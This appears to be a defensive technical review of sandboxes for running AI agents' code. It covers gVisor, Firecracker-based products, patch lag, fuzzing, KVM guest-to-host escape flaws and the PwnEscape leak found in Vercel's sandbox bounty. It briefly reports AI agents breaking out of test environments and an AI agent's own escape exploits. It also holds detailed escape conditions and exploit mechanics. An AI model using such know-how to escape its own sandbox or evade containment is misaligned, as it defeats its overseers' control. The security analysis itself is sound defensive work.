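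Many published figures predate that change. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) describes Systrap as a drop-in upgrade, and DigitalOcean's *introducing new runtime performance improvements app platform* says Systrap drastically reduced overhead on a service that runs customers' applications. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*, Junior (2026) asked why new disk tests did not match gVisor's graphs. Zach Koopmans replied that the graphs were about six years old and that Systrap performs much better than the method used for them.

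For whole applications, the slowdown can be small. In a gVisor (2021) post, engineers at the Chinese company Ant reported less than 1% overhead for 70% of their applications and less than 3% for another 25%. They had first spent time finding and removing bottlenecks, so a new user may not do as well immediately. Checks by the Sentry's own seccomp filter also take time, and gVisor (2024) describes work to speed them up without weakening them. Companies now use gVisor for agents on a large scale. An April 2026 post on gVisor's blog describes how Tencent uses it to run sandboxes for training agents.

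### Three measures of the attack surface

Andronchik and Lokhmakov first counted the host system calls that each sandbox makes. Their heavier workload started Python and loaded two data-analysis libraries, and did this 100 times. During the run, a tracing tool recorded every kind of call made by the process that runs the sandbox.

Next, they read the seccomp filter on that process to see how many calls it could make if it tried.

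Finally, they tested whether a program inside the sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past exploits have used, which they call primitives. Nine are system calls, including those for io_uring and user namespaces, three are device files, and two are writable system settings. They count a primitive as reachable if the kernel passes the request to the code that handles it, whether or not that code has a flaw.

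| Product | Engine | Distinct host calls, heavy workload | Calls the filter allows | Primitives reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | Firecracker | 13 | 55 | 7 |
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | 8 | Unknown | 12 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | 25 | No filter | 11 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 41 | 84 | 5 |
| daytona | runc | 62 | No filter | 11 |

The products rank very differently depending on the measure. arrakis makes the fewest host calls but has the most reachable primitives, while gVisor makes more host calls than any microVM but has the fewest reachable primitives. The rankings differ mainly because the first two columns cover what the engine requests from the host, while the last covers what the agent's program can request from the nearest kernel.

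### What the system-call counts leave out

A microVM makes few distinct host calls because its guest kernel handles most operations itself. gVisor has no comparable guest kernel and uses the host for more operations. In a container, the trace includes the agent's own calls.

A count of system calls treats them all as equal, although some lead to far more code than others. For example, a VMM controls KVM through the single system call ioctl, so all of KVM's commands add only one to the count. The trace also misses VM exits, through which the guest reaches KVM without any host system call. It covers only a normal Python program, and an attacker would send requests that no normal program sends, which might lead the VMM to make other calls.

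The filter is a more useful measure because it limits which system calls an attacker can make after taking over the engine. In normal use, e2b made 13 of the 55 calls its filter allows, and gVisor made 41 of 84. A filter that allows 55 calls is not necessarily safer than one that allows 84, because you can't tell from the count which kernel code those calls reach or how many flaws that code has.

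In arrakis, 32 of the 33 threads had a filter, but the researchers could not read how many system calls the filter allows. They consider the unfiltered thread a minor issue because it handles control tasks rather than the guest's requests. This understates the risk, because an attacker who takes over a filtered thread may be able to make the unfiltered one act for them.

Neither microsandbox nor daytona had a filter on any thread. In microsandbox, this matters only once an attacker has exploited a flaw in libkrun, whereas in daytona the agent's program can make unfiltered system calls to the host kernel without needing such a flaw.

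### Whose kernel does a primitive reach?

For microVMs, the primitive counts mostly describe the guest, so they don't directly measure danger to the host. A program in microsandbox that opens io_uring reaches the io_uring code in the guest kernel, and a flaw there lets an attacker take over only the guest. The same program in daytona reaches the host kernel's io_uring code. Both products score 11, but only daytona's score counts ways to attack the host kernel directly.

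gVisor's score means something else again, because a reachable primitive there leads to the Sentry's own code and not to Linux's.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov attribute e2b's score of 7 to Firecracker's strict filter. This is doubtful, because the filter limits the calls Firecracker makes to the host, not the calls a program makes to its guest kernel. The guest's configuration is a more likely cause, since Andronchik and Lokhmakov note elsewhere that e2b's image restricts what ordinary users can open.

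A similar mistake affects another of their tests. Programs in all three microVMs could send nine of ten common commands to device files, but those files belong to the guest kernel, and its own drivers handle the commands. The result therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that a hostile guest can reach the host's drivers.

E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail* applies the same distinction, arguing that running each sandbox in a virtual machine protected the company's customers from Copy Fail. E2B has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits how the flaw works.

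One primitive in arrakis does matter to the host. A program in the sandbox could open /dev/kvm, the device file for creating virtual machines. The researchers sent it three harmless queries, and the replies showed that KVM worked and could give a nested guest up to six virtual processors. They did not create a nested machine, but a working KVM inside the guest means that the host has switched on nested virtualisation, which exposes additional code in the host's own KVM.

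Few agents need to run virtual machines, so operators should turn off nested virtualisation on the host or in the VMM's settings. Removing /dev/kvm from the guest is not enough, because an attacker who controls the guest kernel can use the processor's virtualisation instructions without that file.

The researchers attempted no exploits. They decided against trying old ones because each would test only one flaw, and the engine's design would usually determine the result in advance. Their numbers can therefore help find specific weaknesses, such as arrakis's nested virtualisation, but can't show whether gVisor or Firecracker is harder to escape.

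### What each sandbox reveals about its host

The second measure used 28 probes that read system information inside the sandbox and compared it with the host's. e2b and microsandbox revealed nothing. arrakis revealed the processor model, which its operator can hide with a setting. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the product name stored in its firmware, because the Sentry does not yet replace those two values.

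daytona revealed ten details, including the kernel version, the processor's microcode version and the serial numbers of the disks. None of these lets an attacker out of the sandbox. But the kernel version helps them choose a suitable exploit, and the microcode version indicates which protections against processor flaws the host may lack. With the serial numbers, an attacker who rents two sandboxes can tell whether they are on the same machine.

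### Hardening an operator can add

For the third measure, Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for seven Linux protections around each engine: seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux, user namespaces, reduced capabilities, a limit on the number of processes, and a setting that stops a program from gaining new privileges. gVisor had four by default, e2b two, arrakis and daytona one each, and microsandbox none.

These numbers are hard to compare because gVisor's basic design depends on such protections, while a microVM adds them to its existing boundary. The researchers therefore prefer to count the protections that an operator cannot add without changing the product's source code. They found none for the three microVM products, one for gVisor and five for daytona. gVisor discards any AppArmor profile the operator requests.

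daytona's result comes mainly from one line in its source code, which starts every container in Docker's privileged mode. This turns off Docker's seccomp filter and AppArmor profile and rules out user namespaces. The researchers credit daytona with reduced capabilities because the container's first process had none, but privileged mode can give them back to the agent's program. The sandbox was not completely open, since their probe could open only 4 of the 25 device files it tried. Even so, an operator who wants to run hostile code in daytona would have to change the product first.

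microsandbox's score of zero may partly reflect how the test ran it. The researchers found its process running with full root rights on the host. Microsandbox's README from April 2026 says that the product needs no root rights and runs inside the program that calls it. An operator can therefore probably start it from an ordinary account, which would leave an attacker who escapes into that process with far less access.

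The researchers inferred most of the remaining options from source code without trying them. User namespaces are the least certain, because a microVM needs access to KVM and may lose that access inside a user namespace. The researchers also did not test whether any of the protections stops an attack.

### How quickly the engines published fixes

A fix for an engine reaches the operator only after the engine's developers publish it and then the product's developers adopt the new version.

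The first step, releasing a fix, usually happened on the day the developers announced the flaw. This was true of all five Firecracker flaws on record, all three in Cloud Hypervisor and 15 of 16 in runc. The remaining runc fix took 26 days. These figures reflect coordination more than speed, because developers usually keep a flaw private until the fix is ready. The delay would then be zero even if they had known about the flaw for a year.

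gVisor's developers work the other way round and often publish the fix long before the CVE. For four recent flaws, the fixed version came out between 165 and 458 days earlier. Andronchik and Lokhmakov regard this as better for the operator than a coordinated announcement. That is true for anyone who installs every release. An operator who updates only when a CVE appears is worse off, because attackers can study the published fix for months before that operator hears of the flaw.

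### How quickly the products adopted them

The second step depends on version pinning, where a product's code names one fixed version of the engine. Pinning lets the developers test that version and know that every customer runs it, but security fixes don't arrive until somebody changes the version number.

**arrakis.** The developers pinned Cloud Hypervisor 44.0 in the installation script on 4 February 2025. The script still used that version 471 days later, although Cloud Hypervisor had made 12 more releases. Two of those releases fixed serious flaws: CVE-2026-27211, which could expose host files through a crafted disk image, and CVE-2026-45782, a memory error in the virtual disk that could lead to a full escape.

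The pinned version was 471 days old, but the patch lag was shorter because the fixes for the two flaws had been public for 90 days and 7 days. The researchers inferred the exposure from the version number and did not test version 44.0 for either flaw. The project was still neglected, and its history may explain why. According to AI Engineer's *Arrakis* (2025), a solo founder built the product and later joined OpenAI. Anyone considering arrakis now should check the version in the installation script and be prepared to maintain the software themselves.

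**e2b.** The researchers report that the version for self-hosted installations had not changed for 399 days. This figure cannot be right, because they date the pinned build of Firecracker 1.14.1 to April 2025, and Firecracker's developers did not add PCI support, which first appeared in the earlier version 1.13.0, until August of that year. E2B's *fc-versions* (2025), the repository for these builds, dates from December 2025. *Move memfile dirty tracking to Firecracker*, a code change proposed by ValentaTomas (2026), still referred to versions 1.12 and 1.10 in February 2026.

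They also report that e2b had gone at least 44 days without the fix for CVE-2026-5747, the flaw in Firecracker's PCI code. The delay is plausible for version 1.14.1, but it matters only if e2b turns on Firecracker's optional PCI support, and the researchers do not show that it does. Versions 1.12 and 1.10 do not contain the flawed code.

E2B's hosted service may run a different version. Under the instructions in E2B's *fc-versions*, staff try a new build on some users, extend it to everyone, and only then change the public default. Hosted customers can therefore receive a fix before self-hosted operators do, but they cannot check this from outside. According to the same instructions, the default is set in a source-code file, but the researchers confirmed it from a README, which might have been out of date.

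**microsandbox**'s developers adopted a new version of libkrun every one to three months. No flaws in libkrun have been published, so nobody can tell whether any of those delays left users exposed.

**Daytona's** standard installation uses Docker's own packages, which include a recent version of runc. In May 2026 this was 1.3.5, which had fixes for all the runc flaws of the previous two years. An operator who installed runc from Ubuntu 24.04's archive would not have received the fixes for three serious flaws from November 2025, because Ubuntu had judged those fixes too intrusive to add to its older version.

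runc's developers have since fixed another flaw in version 1.3.6. OSV's *CVE-2026-41579* explains that a malicious image could make runc delete certain files on the host or create links there. The flaw is not exploitable under Docker, so daytona's standard installation should be safe from it even with version 1.3.5.

**gVisor.** The product and the engine are the same project, so an operator who follows its releases has no second step to wait for.

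Strong isolation did not guarantee fast patching. arrakis, which uses virtual machines, had the oldest engine, while daytona had a current one despite having the weakest isolation. An operator can reduce the risk of running an outdated engine by checking its version separately from the product's, ideally with an automatic alert for new engine security releases.

### Published flaws in the engines

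Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 11 CVEs in the five engines for the two years to May 2026. They also looked for fuzzing that outsiders can verify.

| Engine | CVEs | Classed as escapes | Public fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | 4 | Two test programs on a shared service |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuous, with public results |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 18 test programs, built but not run automatically |
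| libkrun | 0 | 0 | None |

The Linux kernel, on which all five products depend, had about 3,500 CVEs in the same period.

Flaws labelled "escape" require very different conditions. Three of runc's four are from November 2025. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains that they bypass runc's limits on writing to certain system files, and that an attacker exploits them by starting a container with special mount settings. An agent that can only run programs in an existing container does not control those settings, but one that builds its own container images might, because image build instructions can include them.

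One of Firecracker's two is the jailer flaw, which code inside a guest cannot use. That leaves one possible guest-to-host escape, the PCI flaw.

The researchers cite Firecracker as proof that a small attack surface is not enough, since it has the strictest filter they measured and both of its flaws were escapes. Both flaws were in Firecracker's own programs, so the filter could not have prevented either. The researchers wrongly place them in kernel code that the filter still allows. Their general point is still correct, because a small program can contain a serious mistake.

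### Fuzzing and its limits

gVisor has the best public record of fuzzing. Its developers continuously run syzkaller, a tool that sends large numbers of unusual system calls to a kernel, and publish the results. They also have a separate fuzzer for the code that builds seccomp filters.

Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzers for its devices and file formats, but its automatic checks only compile them without running them. One covers the virtual disk, the device that contained CVE-2026-45782. A security researcher from the Qubes OS project found that flaw in a manual review. Regular fuzzing might have found it sooner, although fuzzing can easily miss errors that depend on the timing of disk operations.

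The researchers found no public fuzzing of Firecracker, although they had assumed it existed. They found only a build option that makes the program more predictable for someone else's fuzzer. AWS probably runs its own tests privately, so the table shows the minimum amount of fuzzing for each engine.

The researchers also traced five flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no record that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. This is weak evidence about whether fuzzing works, because a bug never receives a CVE if a fuzzer finds it before release or the developers fix it quietly.

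gVisor is the only product that the researchers rate as resistant to escape without reservations. They base this on its low primitive count, its fuzzing and the absence of escapes in the two-year period. The last two are good reasons to trust it, though its earlier record includes an escape from 2018. The primitive count is weaker support, for the reasons above, so an operator shouldn't conclude that gVisor is safer than a well-maintained Firecracker.

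### Why zero published flaws is not evidence of safety

libkrun has never had a published CVE. A CVE appears only if someone looks for a flaw, finds it and reports it, and somebody then publishes an entry. The zero could therefore mean that libkrun has no flaws, that few people have looked, or that its developers fixed flaws without announcing them.

The second explanation is the most likely. libkrun has about 72,000 lines of Rust, not many fewer than Firecracker's 85,000, and software of that size almost always contains bugs. But libkrun has received much less attention than Firecracker. It has about 2,100 GitHub stars, compared with 34,200 for Firecracker, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzing and no academic study of its security.

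Firecracker's history shows the risk of relying on a clean record. The researchers had written in their notes that it had no published escape, but they had to revise this after the two announcements in 2026.

An operator who chooses microsandbox should treat libkrun's security as unknown. The sensible precautions are to run it from an account without administrator rights, add a seccomp filter, and keep other customers' data off the same host.

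## ITScape, Januscape and Zapscape: flaws inside the KVM hypervisor

The three microVM products in that comparison use different VMMs, but they all rely on KVM. In the summer of 2026, Hyunwoo Kim, the researcher who had disclosed Dirty Frag, published three KVM flaws that let a guest attack its host. ITScape (CVE-2026-46316) affects hosts with ARM processors, while Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) and Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) affect hosts with x86 processors, such as those from Intel and AMD.

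### Why confining the VMM does not contain a KVM flaw

KVM is part of the host kernel, so an attacker who can run code through a flaw in KVM has the kernel's full rights. A flaw in a VMM gives the attacker fewer rights. For example, an attacker who exploited the flaw that AWS reported in Firecracker's PCI code would still be inside the Firecracker process, which the jailer can confine. The host kernel enforces the jailer's limits, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore them and read the memory of every guest on the machine.

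Changing the VMM doesn't remove a KVM flaw. Kim warns in *Zapscape* that the flaw reported there can threaten large cloud companies that wrote their own virtualisation software, because the flaw does not depend on QEMU.

Few escapes of this kind had become public before 2026. Wilhelm (2021), writing for Google's Project Zero, believed his account of CVE-2021-29657 was the first published description of a KVM escape that didn't rely on a flaw in a program such as QEMU. CVE-2021-29657 was exploitable for only about five months before its discovery, so he expected most real systems to be safe from it. Kim's three flaws stayed in the kernel for two to 16 years.

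An attacker needs control of the guest kernel to use any of the three flaws. The threat model already assumes this, and Kim notes that cloud customers usually have root in their own virtual machines. Declaw's test showed that a microVM confines Dirty Frag to the guest, but an attacker without root could still use that flaw, or one like it, to become root there before exploiting one of the three.

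### ITScape and the virtual interrupt controller

A device sends an interrupt when it needs the processor's attention, such as when a packet arrives. On many ARM computers, a component called the Interrupt Translation Service (ITS) receives messages from devices and looks up which interrupt each message stands for and which processor should handle it. KVM can emulate an ITS for a guest inside the host kernel, which is faster than passing every interrupt through the VMM process.

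KVM keeps a cache of recent translations. It also counts the references to each interrupt's record and frees the record's memory when the count reaches zero. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* explains that several operations running at once could each drop the cache's single reference to a record. The count then reached zero too early, and KVM kept using memory it had already freed, an error called a use-after-free.

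The guest can cause these operations by writing to the ITS's registers from two virtual processors. According to MITRE's public register entry, *CVE-2026-46316*, the attacker controls the timing and needs no privileges on the host. The faulty code entered the kernel in April 2024, and developers fixed it in June 2026. ITScape does not use nested virtualisation, so an ordinary guest with a virtual ITS could attack an unpatched ARM host.

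The program that Kim published with *ITScape* runs a command on the host as root, so Red Hat's description of the main effect as instability or a crash is too mild.

### Which runtimes gave the guest an ITS

An ARM host was not exposed to ITScape if its VMM gave guests no virtual ITS. *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) describes how the company NOFire checked several runtimes for this device. They included urunc, which runs unikernels (programs built together with only the parts of an operating system they need); Kata Containers, which runs each container in a virtual machine; and Dragonball, a VMM that Kata can use.

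| Runtime | Did the guest get a virtual ITS? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| urunc | No | A seccomp filter stops the VMM from creating it |
| Firecracker up to 1.12.1 | No | The program has no code for it |
| Firecracker from 1.13.0 | Yes | The program creates it for every guest |
| QEMU | Yes | Created in the tested set-up |
| Cloud Hypervisor 41.0.0 | Yes | Created in the tested set-up |
| Kata with Dragonball, QEMU or Firecracker from 1.13.0 | Yes | The VMM creates it |

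To confirm that the filter was responsible, NOFire removed it from urunc, and the guest could then reach the ITS. Seccomp filters normally give little protection against flaws in KVM, but this one blocks the command the VMM uses to create the device in KVM, so the guest has no device to attack.

Operators could not simply copy the filter to another VMM. Seccomp can check an ioctl command's number but cannot read the data the command points to, which contains the device type. urunc's filter therefore probably blocks every device that a VMM would create with this command, including the main interrupt controller, which a normal Linux guest on ARM usually needs. For such guests, the VMM itself has to leave the ITS out. QEMU's usual machine type for ARM has an option to do this, but the ITS is on by default.

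According to Nanos, Firecracker's developers added the ITS in version 1.13.0 because PCI needs it, and did not mention it in the change log. They left PCI off by default, so most operators were safe from the flaw in the PCI code. But every guest on ARM received the ITS even with PCI off, so an operator who read the release notes and kept the default settings would still have been open to ITScape.

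Running a current Firecracker and updating the host kernel is a better remedy than going back to Firecracker 1.12.1, which contains the serious jailer flaw that AWS fixed in January 2026.

NOFire's comparison shows where a guest could reach the ITS, but not where an attack would succeed. For most of the runtimes, the test only read a register that identifies the device. NOFire separately reproduced the full exploit on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small ARM computer from Nvidia, with the kernel's address randomisation turned off. Address randomisation hides where the kernel's code is in memory, so the exploit was easier than it would be on a normal host.

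Nanos is a co-founder of NOFire and one of urunc's developers, so he has an interest in urunc doing well. He still openly acknowledges that a single configuration change in urunc would expose the device. He credits older versions of Firecracker with the more durable protection, since they have no code that could create an ITS.

### Shadow page tables and nested virtualisation

The two x86 flaws are in KVM's code for shadow page tables. The kernel gives each program its own range of memory addresses and keeps page tables that translate these into physical locations.

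When a program in a guest uses a memory address, the address must be translated twice. The guest kernel's page tables translate it into a location in the guest's memory. Because the guest's memory is only part of the host's, a second set of tables, which KVM maintains, translates that location into one in the host's memory. Current Intel and AMD processors can follow both sets of tables in hardware. Intel calls the second set EPT, and AMD calls it NPT. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, uses "two dimensional paging" for both.

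Older processors could follow only one set of page tables, so KVM combined the two translations in a single table, the shadow page table, and had to update it whenever the guest changed its own tables. Hosts with modern processors rarely need this code for ordinary guests, but it is still in KVM.

Nested virtualisation, where a guest starts a virtual machine of its own, brings the code back into use. An address in the nested guest has to be translated into the nested guest's memory, then into the outer guest's memory, and then into the host's. The processor can handle only two of these three steps, so KVM merges the last two into a shadow page table.

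The outer guest writes one of the tables that KVM merges, and a hostile guest can fill it with entries that no normal hypervisor would write. Like QEMU's floppy controller, KVM then has to interpret data from an attacker and keep its own records consistent, but KVM does this inside the host kernel.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that most installations never use the shadow-paging code. He added that the code had received minimal review because nested virtualisation is optional.

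### Januscape and Zapscape

KVM stores each piece of a shadow page table in a block of memory called a shadow page, along with a description of the page's purpose, called its role. To exploit Januscape, the guest changes a mapping in a way that makes KVM reuse a shadow page whose role no longer fits. This mismatch can lead to a use-after-free, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*.

The error was present from August 2010 until June 2026, according to commit dates from Kim quoted in Security Affairs' *Januscape*. Intel and AMD hosts share the faulty code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Kim believes Januscape is the first publicly known guest-to-host exploit that works on both.

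Zapscape is a different error in the same part of KVM, present from July 2020 to July 2026. When KVM has too many shadow pages, it removes some of them and the pages below them. The code did not check whether a lower page was also the top of another table, so KVM could release a page that was still in use.

On Intel hosts, Zapscape also requires the host to let the outer guest use both four-level and five-level EPT page tables for its nested guests. The processor follows these levels from the top down to find a location in memory. An Intel host that offers only one of these depths is safe from Zapscape but not from Januscape. Kim's description gives no such condition for AMD.

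Two Amazon engineers, Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul, had already found another use-after-free in the shadow-paging code in March, through fuzzing. Roy (2026), in *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*, reports that the bug had been in the code since Linux 5.13. A guest could exploit it if nested virtualisation was on, or if the host used shadow paging for ordinary guests. The engineers showed that it could crash the host and corrupt kernel memory, but did not show an escape.

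### Turning nested virtualisation off

An ordinary guest cannot use Januscape or Zapscape against the host if nested virtualisation is off. Kim published Januscape on 6 July with a program that crashes the host. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) reports that Talos, a Linux distribution for Kubernetes, had no fixed image that day. Its users could only turn off nested virtualisation, which some set-ups could not work without.

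When the fixed kernel arrived, Cozystack advised users who had turned off nested virtualisation to upgrade and turn it back on. That was sound advice only for those who needed the feature. Anyone else who followed it became vulnerable again to Zapscape, which was still in the kernel. Users who upgraded but left the feature off were already protected from both flaws when Kim published Zapscape a few weeks later.

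This setting is much easier to choose before a flaw appears than afterwards. Red Hat tells operators to unload KVM's modules if they are running, then check that the new value has taken effect. Linux cannot unload KVM while guests are using it, so every sandbox on the host has to stop or move first. An emergency change is therefore almost as disruptive as installing a new kernel. Red Hat says version 7 of its distribution leaves nested virtualisation off by default, but operators should check the default in other versions.

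As of May 2026, the sandbox product arrakis had nested virtualisation on by default, so an agent with root inside a sandbox would have met the main condition for exploiting both x86 flaws.

Some operators need nested virtualisation because they rent virtual machines from a cloud company and run microVMs inside them. *JANUS*, which presents a faster design for it, calls this nesting unavoidable for secure containers on today's virtualised clouds. An agent in the microVM would have to escape into the rented machine and take over its kernel before it could use either flaw against the cloud company's host. The operator already controls that kernel, so the risk falls mainly on the cloud company and its other customers. An operator can avoid the nesting by renting physical machines, or by running gVisor with Systrap, which needs no virtualisation hardware.

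The flaws also give ordinary users on the host a way to become root. Kim (2026) points out in *Januscape* that distributions such as Red Hat's let every user open /dev/kvm. An attacker on the host can use that file to create a guest and attack the kernel from there, which Kim says is easier than attacking from a rented guest. Operators should let only the accounts that run VMMs open /dev/kvm, and should not pass the file into a container that runs an agent's code.

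### What the public demonstrations prove

Kim has not released a finished attack tool for any of the three flaws.

| Flaw | Public demonstration | Claimed but not published |
|---|---|---|
| ITScape | Runs a command as root on an emulated ARM host | A version that works against real systems |
| Januscape | Crashes the host from inside a guest | Running code on the host, including in Google's kvmCTF |
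| Zapscape | Runs a command as root on an emulated AMD host | None |

Kim's ITScape program starts on the host as an ordinary user and creates the guest that carries out the attack. It also does some preparation from the host that a real attacker would have to do from inside the guest. In Kim's judgement, someone who knows a cloud company's software would find it fairly easy to adapt the program to attack entirely from inside a guest. NOFire's test is independent evidence that the exploit also works on a physical ARM machine.

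The Zapscape program also creates its own guest. An attacker who wanted to use it against a cloud would have to move its actions into the guest's kernel and adapt them to the host's configuration. Kim says this is not difficult either.

Januscape's public program runs inside a guest, as a real attack would, but it only crashes the host. The Trail of Bits agent's own Januscape exploit also only froze the host. Code execution through Januscape is plausible because Kim demonstrated it with Zapscape, a similar error in the same code, but outsiders cannot check the claim. In July, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known real attacks.

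Red Hat gives Januscape a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 and rates the difficulty of an attack as high, while the public CVE record lists a score of 8.8 and a low difficulty. A guest can use the flaw to attack the host only if nested virtualisation is on, and neither score reflects whether a particular host has it on.

### What kvmCTF shows about the cost of an escape

Google's kvmCTF programme pays researchers who attack a host through KVM. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) describes the setup as a physical machine that runs one guest. Researchers book a time slot, log into the guest and try to break into the host. They must use a zero-day in the host's KVM code, and they give Google the details only after a public fix exists. The news site Dark Reading notes that flaws in QEMU do not count.

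Google pays $250,000 for a full escape, $100,000 for being able to write anywhere in the host's memory, and $50,000 for being able to read anywhere in it. Less precise access earns $50,000 for writing or $10,000 for reading, and crashing the host earns $20,000. A researcher is paid only for the final result, even if the attack includes several of these steps. The much larger reward for an escape suggests that Google expects taking control of the host to require much more work than causing a crash like the one in Januscape's public demonstration.

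Google first announced a top reward of $99,999, according to SecurityWeek. It had raised the amount by the launch in June 2024, when nobody had yet submitted an exploit. Kim says Januscape later succeeded there as a zero-day. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) gives the full reward in its headline, but Kim's announcement does not state an amount.

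Even if Google did pay $250,000, the reward, like those in kernelCTF, is a poor measure of what the exploit cost to develop. One success also does not show how many skilled people tried and failed.

Kim's success also doesn't show how hard it is to escape from a host with nested virtualisation off. Januscape needs that feature, so Google's test machine presumably had it on, and escaping without it could be considerably harder. Google's *kvmCTF Overview* specifies Linux 6.1.74 on an Intel Xeon Gold 5222, so researchers could not have submitted ITScape, which needs an ARM host. That generation of Xeon also lacks five-level page tables, which probably rules out Zapscape.

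AI models may be making such flaws easier to find. Krell expects automated analysis to uncover more 10- or 15-year-old bugs within 12 to 18 months, because it can examine code that people have neglected. The last escape by Trail of Bits' agent used two KVM flaws but also needed flaws in QEMU and libslirp, so it does not show that a model can escape through KVM alone.

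## PwnEscape: a flaw in the host's network code

Kim's three flaws are in KVM, which only virtual machines use. A guest's packets also reach network code that every Linux computer runs, and in October 2026 Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai published a way to attack the host through it. Yibelo found the flaw, PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), while trying to break out of a commercial sandbox for agents' code.

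### Vercel's challenge

The sandbox belongs to Vercel, a cloud company that hosts applications. Vercel (2026) invited researchers to attack the sandbox from 18 August to 1 September and offered up to $1 million in total. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, chief executive Guillermo Rauch presented the challenge as a response to incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of test environments.

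Vercel rents whole physical machines, called bare-metal hosts, from AWS's EC2 service. Each sandbox has its own Firecracker microVM, and a container inside it runs the customer's code. Vercel assumes that an attacker has root in the container and controls the guest kernel, so it paid nothing for container escapes that went no further than the guest. A firewall on the host checks outgoing connections and can add credentials to them, which keeps the credentials out of the guest.

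Researchers had to reach the host or another customer's sandbox from the microVM, or get past the firewall to reach a forbidden destination or extract data or credentials. Rewards ranged from $1,000 to $50,000 per report, and Vercel required a live demonstration. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an AI model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote a fuzzer, but did not escape.

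According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), Rauch announced on 3 October that the challenge had uncovered a zero-day in KVM. Yibelo received the maximum reward of $50,000. Vercel later reported, as summarised in The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), that the flaw was actually in the kernel's network code and that no participant had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data. Vercel had reserved the top reward for flaws that let an attacker read or modify another customer's data, so it evidently paid for what PwnEscape made possible.

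### A header that changes after the check

An internet packet begins with a header that includes the packet's destination and the header's own length. The packet also contains a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that lets the receiver detect damage. Calculating checksums takes processor time, so a virtio network card lets the guest leave this job to the host, an arrangement called checksum offload. The guest attaches instructions that specify which part of the packet the checksum should cover and where to write the result.

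The host kernel checks the header when the packet arrives but may not calculate the checksum until later, for example when it splits the packet into smaller pieces. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that the kernel did not check the guest's instructions carefully enough. A hostile guest could make it write the checksum over the field in the header that gives the header's length. The header then appeared to be longer than the whole packet. The kernel relied on its earlier check and copied that many bytes, including some from the host memory next to the packet.

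Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* calls this a "time of check to time of use" error, in which a program checks a value and then uses it after the value has changed. Firecracker's PCI flaw was similar, because the guest could change a queue's settings after the device had started. In PwnEscape, the host kernel makes the change on the guest's instructions. iTnews quotes Yibelo's summary: "Different parts of Linux were allowed to trust different versions of the same packet."

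Firecracker's short device list did not help, because the network card is one of the few devices on it. Firecracker passes the packet and its instructions to a TAP device, and the flaw is in the host kernel code that handles them next. Replacing Firecracker with another VMM would not remove the flaw if the guest's packets still reached that code with their instructions attached.

PwnEscape also weakens one of the arguments for microVMs. AWS's engineers had reasoned that a VMM mostly relies on heavily used parts of the host kernel, where researchers had found few bugs. Linux's code for internet packets is as heavily used as any, but Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that kernel developers traced the error to version 2.6.27, from 2008. Normal network drivers send sensible checksum instructions, so 18 years of ordinary traffic would not have exposed the error.

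### What Yibelo demonstrated

Yibelo showed three effects, but only one of them on Vercel's real service.

| Effect | Where he showed it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading host memory | Vercel's production sandboxes | Control of a guest that can send packets |
| Crashing the host | His own machines, set up to match Vercel's | Two specially made packets |
| Running code on the host as root | His own machines | In the published Firecracker escape, Firecracker ran as root without the jailer |

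The Hacker News reports that each packet could leak about 32 bytes of host memory, and that the guest could repeat this indefinitely. At 10,000 packets a second, it would leak about 320 kilobytes a second. Firecracker's limits on network traffic could slow the leak, but they offer little protection against a crash that takes only two packets to trigger.

Leaking host memory is a particular concern for Vercel's design because the firewall holds customers' credentials on the host. Keeping them out of the guest protects them from an agent that misbehaves inside its sandbox, but not necessarily from one that can read the host's memory. Nobody has reported recovering such a credential, and the attacker gets whatever is next to the packet in memory. The leak also reveals how the host's memory is arranged, which helps with further attacks.

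Yibelo said the root result was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment." pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's configuration and considered the sandbox better hardened than is usual in the industry, so carelessness by the operator doesn't explain the leak.

### Could the jailer have contained the attacker?

In the escape that iTnews describes, Yibelo used his access to host memory to make the Firecracker process run a function of his choice. He had started Firecracker 1.16.1 directly as root, so the function ran as root. With the jailer, it would have run under an account without administrator rights and with access to only a few files. The demonstration printed a message rather than opening a shell, so it doesn't show how much an attacker could do from there.

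iTnews points out that the jailer limits an attacker who has taken over the Firecracker process. But Yibelo had access to host memory before he took over the process. The kernel keeps its records of each process's account, files and permitted system calls in that same memory. An attacker who can change any part of it can remove the jailer's restrictions, just as an attacker with a flaw in KVM can.

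It is less clear how freely an attacker can write to memory with PwnEscape. In its first account, quoted by Cybernews, pwn.ai claimed "selected 64-byte host-kernel writes" after careful preparation. If an attacker could change only a few places in memory, the jailer might block the easiest route and force them to find another. The later exploit appears to have had more control, since it located and redirected one particular process. The jailer would therefore probably make an escape harder but not reliably prevent it. The available accounts describe no attempt with the jailer on.

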